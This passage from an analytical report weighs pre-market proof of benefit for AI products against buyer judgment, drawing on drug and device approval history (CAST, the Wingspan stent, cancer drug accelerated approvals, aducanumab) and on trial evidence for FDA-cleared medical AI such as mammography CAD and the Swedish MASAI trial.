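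The case for leaving the judgment to buyers is stronger for worth than for safety, because worth varies more from place to place. A head teacher, unlike a national regulator, knows whether a maths tutoring program would fill a gap in the school's staff. Proving benefit before sale is even harder for general-purpose models, because a developer would have to prove the benefit of thousands of uses or choose a few that might not matter to most buyers.

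Another objection is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to a White House adviser's suggestion that advanced models should be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. Its main example is the heart drug propranolol, a beta blocker. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Estimates cited in the article attribute thousands of deaths a year to this and related delays. The article attributes such delays to the bias towards refusal that the Tony Blair Institute also describes.

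The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model is typically in use. The comparison exaggerates the regulator's share of the delay, because the figure for drugs includes the time from their discovery in the laboratory. But if a model would be useful for 12 months, even a six-month trial would use up half of that time.

Other examples support review before sale. Javorsky recalls that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up thalidomide for lack of evidence that it was safe, while in other countries it caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children. Norway's need clause doesn't seem to have delayed important drugs. Brooks and Geyer report that these drugs got through review faster because officials rejected unneeded ones without a full evaluation.

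The critics also want any safety evaluation to count the benefits lost through delay, which means asking the state to judge worth after all.

People on both sides accept that approval rules favour large companies. A company with sales of $1 billion can easily afford a $5 million trial, but a start-up with $2 million in the bank can't. Javorsky concedes that the cost of regulation shuts many smaller companies out of drug development, and AI Now accepts that the FDA's hurdles hinder competition. R Street adds that established companies could help write rules that raise their rivals' costs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators in 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI. His request doesn't prove that he wanted to raise rivals' costs, but it makes the worry reasonable.

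The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials with the power to hold back a product would use that power against companies they disliked. A vaguer test would make this easier, and "needed" is vaguer than "safe". Hobæk and Lie describe Norwegian experts using that vagueness to promote careful prescribing, but less scrupulous officials could have used it to do favours. Cato would still rather have a safety regime set out in law and limited to significant risks than the White House's informal vetting of the most capable models.

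The two camps partly agree about existing law. R Street, like Raji and colleagues, expects the FTC to pursue deceptive sellers, and it accepts that regulators such as the FDA should deal with AI in their own fields.

### Whose money, and whose life

Buyers tend to judge worth well when they spend their own money, can tell whether the product works, and live with the results. Someone who pays for an app that drafts letters meets all three conditions and can cancel if the letters are bad, so a government appraisal would probably add little.

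Medicine is different because NHS patients don't pay the price of their drugs, and a patient who recovers can't tell whether the drug was responsible. Health technology assessment exists largely because a collective payer like the NHS needs a way to decide what to buy on behalf of taxpayers. That is a reason to control what the payer buys, but it gives the payer no obvious right to stop other people from spending their own money. Norway's experience after 1994 suggests that controlling purchases can be enough.

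Officials in state schools, public hospitals and government agencies, like those in the NHS, don't pay for the AI systems they choose, and may not want to admit a mistake. Raji and colleagues describe how a governor of Indiana persisted with an automated welfare system, part of a $1.4 billion contract, that increased refusals of applications by 54%. New York's transit authority continued with a face recognition project after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Private buyers also make bad purchases, but they have a stronger reason to stop. When ScaleFactor's customers found errors in their accounts, some went back to hiring accountants.

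Those customers could also see the errors. Quality is harder to judge when failures are rare or slow to appear, or when nobody knows what would have happened without the product. Hundreds of hospitals were using a sepsis prediction model from the software company Epic before outside researchers showed that it performed poorly in a new setting. Large, well-funded customers can still lack expertise. A testing company told Britain's Home Office that its voice recognition software had flagged 97% of the English tests it checked as suspicious. The Home Office couldn't validate the results but began cancelling the visas of people whose tests the company had classed as invalid.

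Even a competent buyer may have no reason to pay for good evidence. Suppose 200 hospitals each spend £50,000 a year on the same software, and a proper trial would cost £1 million. No hospital would spend 20 times its annual fee on a trial, although together they spend £10 million a year on a product that may not work. The state could make the seller run the trial before sale, as AI Now would prefer, or the hospitals could share an assessment body and refuse to buy without its approval. Sharing is usually better, because the hospitals get their evidence and a private clinic that wants the software sooner can still buy it. AI Now credits doctors and insurers with rejecting unhelpful drugs that the FDA had let through, but says such checks are still immature in AI.

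Neither arrangement necessarily protects people who never chose the system. AI Now distinguishes the "users" who buy an AI system from the "subjects" they use it on. For example, landlords buy software that screens prospective tenants. If ten people apply for every flat, a landlord who wrongly rejects a good tenant loses almost nothing, so a cheap and careless report may be a sensible purchase. One such report wrongly linked Davone Jackson to an arrest. He lost a chance of low-income housing and lived in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter for nearly a year. Better information for the landlord wouldn't have helped much, because the landlord didn't suffer the harm.

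A public payer can also overlook losses to other people. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment benefit cases as fraud. An appraisal that counted only the state's budget would have recorded the money withheld from innocent people as a saving.

There is a good case for requiring proof that systems like these are accurate before they are used, though not proof of their overall worth. The seller or the agency would have to measure how often the system wrongly accuses or rejects people, test it on people like those it will affect, and keep the error rate below a set limit. This is closer to certifying safety than to judging worth, and it would also expose products designed for tasks that cannot be done.

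Legal action after a sale is a poor substitute for proof of benefit before it. Warranties mainly protect buyers. Product liability law lets injured people sue even if they never bought the product, but Raji and colleagues found in 2022 that it had never produced a verdict over defective software. Brian Russell, one of the people MiDAS falsely accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

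## Approved drugs and devices that brought patients no benefit

The case for judging worth separately is stronger if regulators often approve products that help nobody. The most careful counts are for cancer drugs, where about half of the approved uses that researchers followed still had no demonstrated effect on survival or quality of life several years after approval. Some cases outside cancer are worse, including heart drugs that killed patients and a stent that caused strokes.

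A drug or device may benefit patients even if no trial has shown that it does. Often no trial has measured the outcome patients care about, and a trial that has may be too small to detect a benefit. Suppose a drug cuts the share of patients who die within a year from 20% to 18%, which saves 20 lives per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so a trial of 500 would probably miss it. Researchers can conclude that a drug has no worthwhile benefit only if their trial was large enough to rule one out.

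A product can pass review without helping patients for several reasons:

- The surrogate endpoint improves, but the outcome it stands for doesn't.
- The trial compares the product with a poor alternative, or with nothing.
- The effect is real but too small to matter to patients.
- Doctors use the product on people unlike those in the trial.
- The maker is late with the follow-up studies it promised, so a useless product stays on sale.

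### Heart drugs that suppressed extra beats

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors gave these patients drugs that suppress the extra beats, hoping to prevent sudden deaths. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the FDA had approved one of the drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a different problem, a dangerously fast rhythm called sustained ventricular tachycardia.

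The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed, so every randomised patient had already responded on the surrogate endpoint. They assigned 755 patients to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989, and a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of deaths.

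The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also set off fatal rhythms, which the surrogate didn't capture. Doctors would have struggled to notice this in their own practice, because if a drug caused a patient's sudden death after a heart attack, it would have looked as though the drug had failed to save them.

CAST showed harm, a much stronger finding than a lack of benefit, but only in people who had recently had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, to patients with heart conditions the trial had not covered.

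### A stent that widened arteries

The Wingspan stent is a small metal tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the brain. The FDA authorised it in 2005 under an exemption for devices that treat rare conditions, which required a probable benefit but not proof of effectiveness. Early studies of procedures to open such arteries, mostly done without randomised comparison groups, had found that the arteries widened and blood flow improved, according to *Spanning from the West to East*. It therefore seemed reasonable to expect that patients would have fewer strokes.

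The SAMMPRIS trial tested this in 451 patients who had recently had a minor stroke, or a brief blockage whose symptoms passed, because an artery in the brain had narrowed by 70–99%. All received aspirin, a second drug against clotting, and treatment to lower their blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers randomly assigned 224 of them to have a stent as well. *Treatment and imaging of intracranial atherosclerotic stenosis* reports that 15% of the stent group had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 6% of the others. After 32 months the figures were 23% and 15%. In a trial of a different stent, they were 36% and 15% after a year.

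Farooq, Al-Ali and colleagues (2014), in *Reviving Intracranial Angioplasty and Stenting*, point out that the patients on medical treatment alone did better than those in an earlier trial, run before doctors treated blood pressure and cholesterol so aggressively. Comparing stented patients with those older results could have made the stent seem responsible for an improvement that came from the drugs.

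Supporters of stenting reply that most of the harm came in the first month, and that experienced surgeons could reduce it. *Wingspan Stenting for Severe Symptomatic Intracranial Atherosclerotic Stenosis in 433 Patients* reports that after the first 30 days of SAMMPRIS, only 2.6% of the stent group had a disabling or fatal stroke, compared with 6.7% of the other group. But this calculation leaves out 33 stent patients and 17 others, presumably mostly because they had already had a stroke or died, so it no longer compares the groups that were randomly assigned. Over the whole trial, 21 stent patients and 18 others had disabling or fatal strokes. SAMMPRIS is good evidence against using this stent routinely in patients like these, but it doesn't rule out that some patients would benefit from a stent.

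### Cancer drugs in Europe

Trials of cancer drugs often measure progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. A drug can extend this time without helping patients live longer.

Davis, Naci and colleagues (2017), in *Availability of evidence of benefits on overall survival and quality of life*, followed 48 cancer drugs that the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, approved for 68 uses between 2009 and 2013. At approval, trials had shown longer survival for 24 of the uses and better quality of life for another five. The other 39 (57%) had no evidence of either. After a median of 5.4 years on the market, 33 uses (49%) still had none.

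Some of the drugs with no shown benefit at approval may still have helped patients. Of the 39 such uses, 11 had been tested against another active treatment, and in 10 of those survival was similar. A drug that matches an effective one can still help patients who can't tolerate the older drug. For eight uses, the trials had no comparison group, so they couldn't show how the drug affected survival. In the remaining 20, companies had compared the drug with a placebo or added it to existing treatment, and found no survival gain. That is more worrying, but only 18 of the 68 uses had a trial designed mainly to measure survival. In some trials, patients in the comparison group also switched to the new drug when their cancer grew, which can hide a real effect. Davis and colleagues note that some drugs showed no survival gain even when patients didn't switch.

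There is even less evidence about quality of life. None of the main trials used it as the primary outcome. *Assessment of Food and Drug Administration– and European Medicines Agency–Approved Systemic Oncology Therapies* found published quality-of-life results for only 40% of 214 uses of cancer drugs approved in the United States, including results published after approval.

Where drugs did extend life, the gain at approval ranged from 1.0 to 5.8 months, with a median of 2.7. Davis and colleagues could rate 23 of the uses that extended life on a scale developed by European cancer specialists, and only 11 met its threshold for meaningful benefit. A later review of European approvals, *Oncologic Drugs Approval in Europe for Solid Tumors*, found a median gain of 2.8 months.

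Even some of the better ratings may be too generous. In one trial, breast cancer patients given lapatinib and trastuzumab lived 4.5 months longer than those given lapatinib alone. But the EMA, in its own report, described lapatinib alone as "without established efficacy" for these patients, so the combination may have been little better than a good alternative. Germany's assessors, whose main job is to compare new drugs with existing care, often find no proof of added benefit.

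### Accelerated approval in the United States

Lecanemab initially received accelerated approval, which the FDA reserves for serious diseases. The surrogate endpoint must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial. The results of those trials show how often the FDA's predictions were right.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked at uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from the FDA more than five years earlier. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period but counted only survival as a benefit.

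| Study | Approvals followed | Benefit counted | Benefit shown | Benefit not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | 68 European uses, 2009–13 | Survival or quality of life | 35 | 33 |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 US accelerated uses, 2013–17 | Survival or quality of life | 20 | 19 without benefit in confirmatory trials, 7 awaiting results |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 US accelerated uses, 2012–20 | Survival only | 27 | 30 without benefit in trials, 33 unknown |

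Naci and colleagues counted a gain as a benefit only if it was statistically significant, so some of the 30 uses they classed as having no benefit may have a small one. The 33 uses they classed as unknown include some where the drug was tested without a comparison group and some where the trial hadn't run long enough.

The FDA often accepts a second surrogate result as confirmation of the first. By November 2024 it had converted 51 of the 90 uses to regular approval, but only 25 of those had been shown to extend life. Better evidence rarely follows conversion, when a drug's maker has little to gain from a trial that might find no benefit. Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, examined 77 confirmatory trials. At conversion, 25 had shown longer survival, and over a median of five more years a survival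 benefit emerged for only seven others.

Accelerated approval at least requires the company to look for a benefit to patients. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of two decades of FDA decisions on adult cancer drugs. Most of the decisions were regular approvals that expanded a drug's uses based on surrogate endpoints, and a regular approval normally doesn't require a confirmatory trial.

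When the FDA requires a study after approval, it may wait years for the result. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although its own experts had argued against approval and objected to the limited safety data. It ordered a further safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the company had enrolled 21 by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, one of the dangers the study was supposed to investigate. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the FDA finds that most follow-up studies are on schedule, but a study that is on schedule may still be years from giving patients an answer.

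Congress has since allowed the FDA to insist that a confirmatory trial begin before it grants accelerated approval, but a guest on KMUW (2023), a public radio station, said the new powers are mostly optional. Two cancer decisions from September 2026 show how much the time from approval to withdrawal can vary. The FDA withdrew its 2020 approval of Zepzelca for people whose small cell lung cancer had grown despite chemotherapy, after a trial failed to show longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). It withdrew its approval of adagrasib plus cetuximab for bowel cancer after about two years, when the combination failed to improve overall or progression-free survival compared with chemotherapy (OncLive, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab*).

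### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an Alzheimer's drug that clears amyloid, as lecanemab does. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because interim results suggested they would not show slower cognitive decline. That October, after analysing a larger set of data, it announced it would seek approval after all. In one trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on a placebo, but the other trial did not replicate this, according to *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies for Alzheimer’s Disease*. In an earlier, smaller trial, up to 41% of participants on the highest dose developed brain swelling, although most such abnormalities caused no symptoms.

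In November 2020, the FDA's outside advisers voted overwhelmingly that the evidence did not show the drug to be effective. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services* explains that the advisers never discussed whether amyloid was a suitable surrogate endpoint, because a senior FDA official had indicated that the agency wasn't considering accelerated approval. In June 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid. *A call for better reporting of trials using surrogate primary endpoints* reports that three advisers resigned.

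A surrogate is most useful before anyone has measured the real outcome. Biogen had already measured that outcome for aducanumab in two large trials, and the results conflicted. The FDA then relied on the surrogate, for which the results were clearer but less important.

Biogen set a list price of $56,000 a year, then cut it by nearly half that December. The same month, the EMA's drug committee recommended refusing the drug. It considered the trial results conflicting and said that nobody had established a link between clearing amyloid and patients getting better. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022, before the EU made a final decision.

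Also in April 2022, Medicare limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in trials. This closed most of the American market to the drug, because most people with Alzheimer's are over 65. Biogen had started a study of how the drug performed in ordinary clinics, but ended it in May 2022 with 29 participants because it now expected few doctors to prescribe the drug (*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*). In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* says the company cited other priorities and denied any concern about safety or efficacy. Biogen also ended the confirmatory trial that the FDA had required.

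We will therefore probably never know whether aducanumab worked. Lecanemab's later trial result suggests that the FDA's prediction had some basis. *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer's Treatment Availability* argued against Medicare's draft restriction, pointing out that accelerated approval already required a confirmatory trial and let the FDA withdraw the drug if the trial failed. But the FDA had been slow to use those safeguards with other drugs, which made them less reassuring.

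### The case for approving early

Someone with months to live can't wait years for a trial to finish. Naci and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for approving drugs early, though they criticize how the FDA does it. They estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave Medicare patients 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three of the 90 drug uses, including nivolumab for melanoma and pembrolizumab for a common type of lung cancer, accounted for 68% of that total. If the FDA had waited for proof of longer survival, many patients would have died before they could get these drugs.

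The other 87 uses together added about 24,000 years. Slightly more patients took drugs for uses with no survival benefit than for uses with one. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or an average of about $263,000 per year of life gained. A common American benchmark is $100,000 to $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year. The cost per year of life gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

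These estimates are rough. The model counted survival gains that could have been due to chance and left out the harm that toxic drugs did to patients who did not benefit from them. It also left out improvements in quality of life, although earlier research that Naci and colleagues cite found such improvements for fewer than 5% of cancer drugs approved between 2000 and 2020.

Drug companies have produced more favourable estimates. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients in ordinary practice did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than on existing treatments. Three of the four researchers worked for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. More importantly, the study was not randomised, so the patients who got the new drugs may have been healthier to begin with.

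Nobody could have known in advance which three uses would do so much good. That is a fair argument for approving some drugs that turn out to be useless, but not for leaving them on sale. Breast cancer uses without a survival benefit kept their provisional approval for an average of 36 months, while those with one reached a final decision in 16 months. More patients therefore received the ineffective treatments. If early access had ended after 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained would have fallen to about $179,000. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* likewise found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, and concluded that patients and doctors should treat a delay as a warning.

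Patients also differ in how much uncertainty they will accept. In research that Naci and colleagues cite, many wanted to be sure that a cancer drug would improve their chance of survival, and some would wait longer for the evidence. Early approval serves both these patients and those who accept more uncertainty only if doctors tell them plainly that nobody has yet shown that the drug extends life.

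In 2024, Hillis and colleagues suggested a similar conditional route for AI medical devices. Neither the United States nor the EU had one at the time. Because software can report on its own performance as it runs, they think regulators could enforce follow-up more strictly than they have for drugs. That would help detect software whose accuracy declines. But accuracy is itself a surrogate, and computer-aided mammography became common before anyone had shown that it helped patients. A conditional clearance would need a deadline for evidence on patients' health, and the regulator would have to withdraw the product if the maker missed that deadline.

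## What is known about the benefit of cleared medical AI

By 5 December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. A census of these devices found only three with a trial designed mainly to measure patients' health. The census missed some good evidence, including a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. But wider searches have found mostly studies of accuracy, and most of these devices still have no public evidence that they benefit patients.

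### A census of 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for evidence on every AI device on the FDA's public list. They used a program to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and makers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They used another program to collect clinical trial registration numbers from the summary pages that the FDA publishes for devices cleared through the 510(k) route. They then looked for papers linked to those numbers and read each trial's registration to see what it measured.

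| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial with a patient-centred primary outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A patient-centred outcome is an effect that matters directly to the patient, such as survival, function or quality of life. The main measure was accuracy or another surrogate endpoint in 28 of the 34 trials, and an aspect of workflow, such as efficiency, in three. Only nine trials had more than 500 participants, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. The paper's abstract calls all 34 trials prospective, but four were retrospective, meaning they used existing records.

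The figure of three describes what the trials set out to measure, so it doesn't mean that three devices have been shown to help patients. It is also likely to be too low as a count of trials. A maker's own trial may appear on an FDA summary page, but a trial run by a university or foreign hospital after clearance usually won't. The census includes no trial known to have taken place entirely in one country outside the United States, so it can't accurately reflect research worldwide. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies and companies' unpublished ones. They also didn't compare AI devices with ordinary ones, so they can't say whether the evidence for AI devices is worse.

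### What other searches found

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for papers using the names of each device and its maker. They found peer-reviewed research on 272 of 691 devices, or 39%, compared with 0.9% in the census. The gap is too large for the census's publication count to serve as a measure of how much research exists.

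European products show a similar pattern. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of 173 CE-marked radiology products, up from 36% of 100 products three years earlier. For 31% of the products, the evidence covered more than the software's own accuracy. This broad category includes studies of whether radiologists read scans better with the software, as well as studies of treatment, survival and cost.

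More papers have been published, but they have added few results on patients' health. Lin, Jain and colleagues read the FDA's summaries of the 691 devices and found patient outcomes in only three. That matches the number in the census, although they read different documents and used a looser definition of outcomes, which included vital signs such as blood pressure.

Randomised trials are also rare in the evidence that makers give the FDA. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public documents for 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them and stated that they had done none for 218. The documents were unclear about the other 180. Twelve of the studies were randomised, which is the source of the often repeated figure of 2%. That figure is a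 share of the 505 devices with a study, and the share of all 903 devices is 1.3%. The true number of randomised studies could be higher, because the documents don't give the design of 259 of the studies.

These American reviews agree that doctors and hospital managers usually can't find out from public information whether a cleared AI device helps patients. But the reviews all draw on the same FDA list, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

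### Are untested devices recalled more often?

Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, writes that devices approved without clinical validation are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. The figure comes from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Makers had recalled 60 of them, some repeatedly, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after accounting for the device's specialty, when the FDA cleared it and whether its maker was publicly traded.

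It didn't take account of whether the product was software alone or included hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues and found that makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that included hardware but only 2.1% of those that were purely software. In the simple comparison by evidence, makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, much like Lee and colleagues' result.

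Most of that difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. They still conclude that missing information about studies is associated with a higher risk of recall. But their hazard ratio of 1.39 has an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

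The reasons for recalls also suggest that a link between poor evidence and recalls is plausible but unproven. Lin, Jain and colleagues list a battery that ran low, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A clinical study of the AI would probably not have prevented any of these problems, but it might have prevented others on their list, such as a product whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis.

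### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) seems to have worked for years as its makers intended without benefiting patients. This early form of medical AI marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist will look at them again. The FDA approved the first system in 1998 through premarket approval, its most rigorous route for devices. Early studies had shown that the software could mark cancers radiologists had overlooked on old mammograms, so it was natural to expect radiologists using it to miss fewer.

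In 2002, Medicare began paying extra for mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD), and CAD spread quickly. It was eventually used in most US screening mammograms and cost more than $400 million a year.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 American breast-screening centres, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection (CAD). At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so about three more in every 100 were called back unnecessarily. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the centres found hardly any more cancers than before. Supporters of CAD could reply that radiologists were still learning to use it and that the study dated from when mammograms were taken on film.

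Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, answered both points with digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. They compared about 496,000 mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 130,000 read without it, by 271 radiologists. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The ASCO Post notes that radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, but this may not be a benefit, because this early abnormality may never become dangerous.

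The women were not randomised, and centres that bought CAD may have differed from those that didn't, so Lehman and colleagues also looked at radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from 0.29 to 0.97. The upper end is close enough to 1 to leave the harm in doubt, but the result makes a worthwhile benefit unlikely. One possible explanation is that some radiologists paid less attention to areas the software hadn't marked. In a commentary on the study, adapted in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for CAD.

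CAD was approved through a stricter route than 510(k), which suggests that the 510(k) route is not the whole problem. Lehman and colleagues' results came 17 years after that approval. The early studies had tested what the software could mark, but its value depended on what radiologists did with the marks.

### The MASAI trial

In much of Europe two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so the useful comparison there is between two radiologists and one radiologist with software. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) found too little evidence to say whether CAD could replace the second reader.

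A Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), has now tested modern AI. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. In the AI group, the software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

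Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and found before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than those that screening finds. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier report of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*

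| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer given the all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. That alone could make the system worth having in a country short of breast radiologists, provided women are no worse off.

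The trial was designed to test that. The researchers had decided beforehand to regard AI support as no worse than double reading if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The estimated rate was 12% lower with AI support, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support narrowly met this criterion.

Some reports, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, present the 12% reduction as an effect of AI support. But the difference was between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which could easily be chance. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls it non-significant. The women in the AI group also had fewer large and fewer aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues report those figures only descriptively.

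It is harder to say whether the extra cancers found at screening were worth finding. With about 53,000 women in each group, screening with AI support found roughly 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis), in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The expert panel thinks benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since small invasive cancers can also be slow-growing. As Sánchez points out, MASAI did not set out to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

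MASAI is nevertheless much better evidence than most AI devices have, and it tested a product that the FDA has cleared. The census almost certainly left the trial out because it took place entirely in Sweden. Even if Abulibdeh and colleagues had found it, they might not have added it to their three, since an interval cancer is a diagnosis rather than a death or a disability.

The MASAI result may not apply to American hospitals, where one radiologist normally reads a mammogram. There is no second reader for the software to replace, so most of the saving in work would disappear. CAD failed to help American radiologists reading alone catch more cancers, and MASAI wasn't designed to test whether AI would.

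The size of the Swedish trial also suggests a limit on how much evidence regulators can reasonably demand. Abulibdeh and colleagues want makers to run trials after clearance that measure patient-centred outcomes in at least 2,000 patients. A group of 2,000 Swedish women would have had three or four interval cancers, far too few for a comparison. A trial of that size could work for a common outcome such as readmission to hospital, but not for a rare one.

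Software also changes while a trial is running. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara and took almost five years from the first participant to the final results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. Comparisons like this are a practical way to apply a trial's result to a newer version, because a version that scores at least as well on the same images is unlikely to do much worse in the clinic if radiologists use it the same way.

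### Other randomised trials

Colonoscopy has some of the best evidence after breast screening. Software can analyze the video during the procedure and mark adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Another trial, of 1,058 patients, found a similar gain. But most of the additional adenomas were small, and neither trial measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

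The software may also cause harm that such trials can't detect. In one study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that adopts the software would have to count the patients who do worse when it isn't available.

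Software that flags blocked arteries in the brain is meant to speed up stroke treatment by alerting doctors sooner. In a randomised trial reported in 2023 by Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, it cut the time from a patient's arrival to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. Brain tissue keeps dying while an artery is blocked, so some patients probably benefited, but the trial was too small to show a difference in disability.

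Fraser writes that very few prospective trials, if any, have shown that an AI tool reduced illness or deaths. The Taiwanese trial of an AI alert for electrocardiograms is an exception.

### Two failures that clearance didn't cause

Abulibdeh and colleagues illustrate the danger of poorly tested devices with two well-known products: Epic's sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments.

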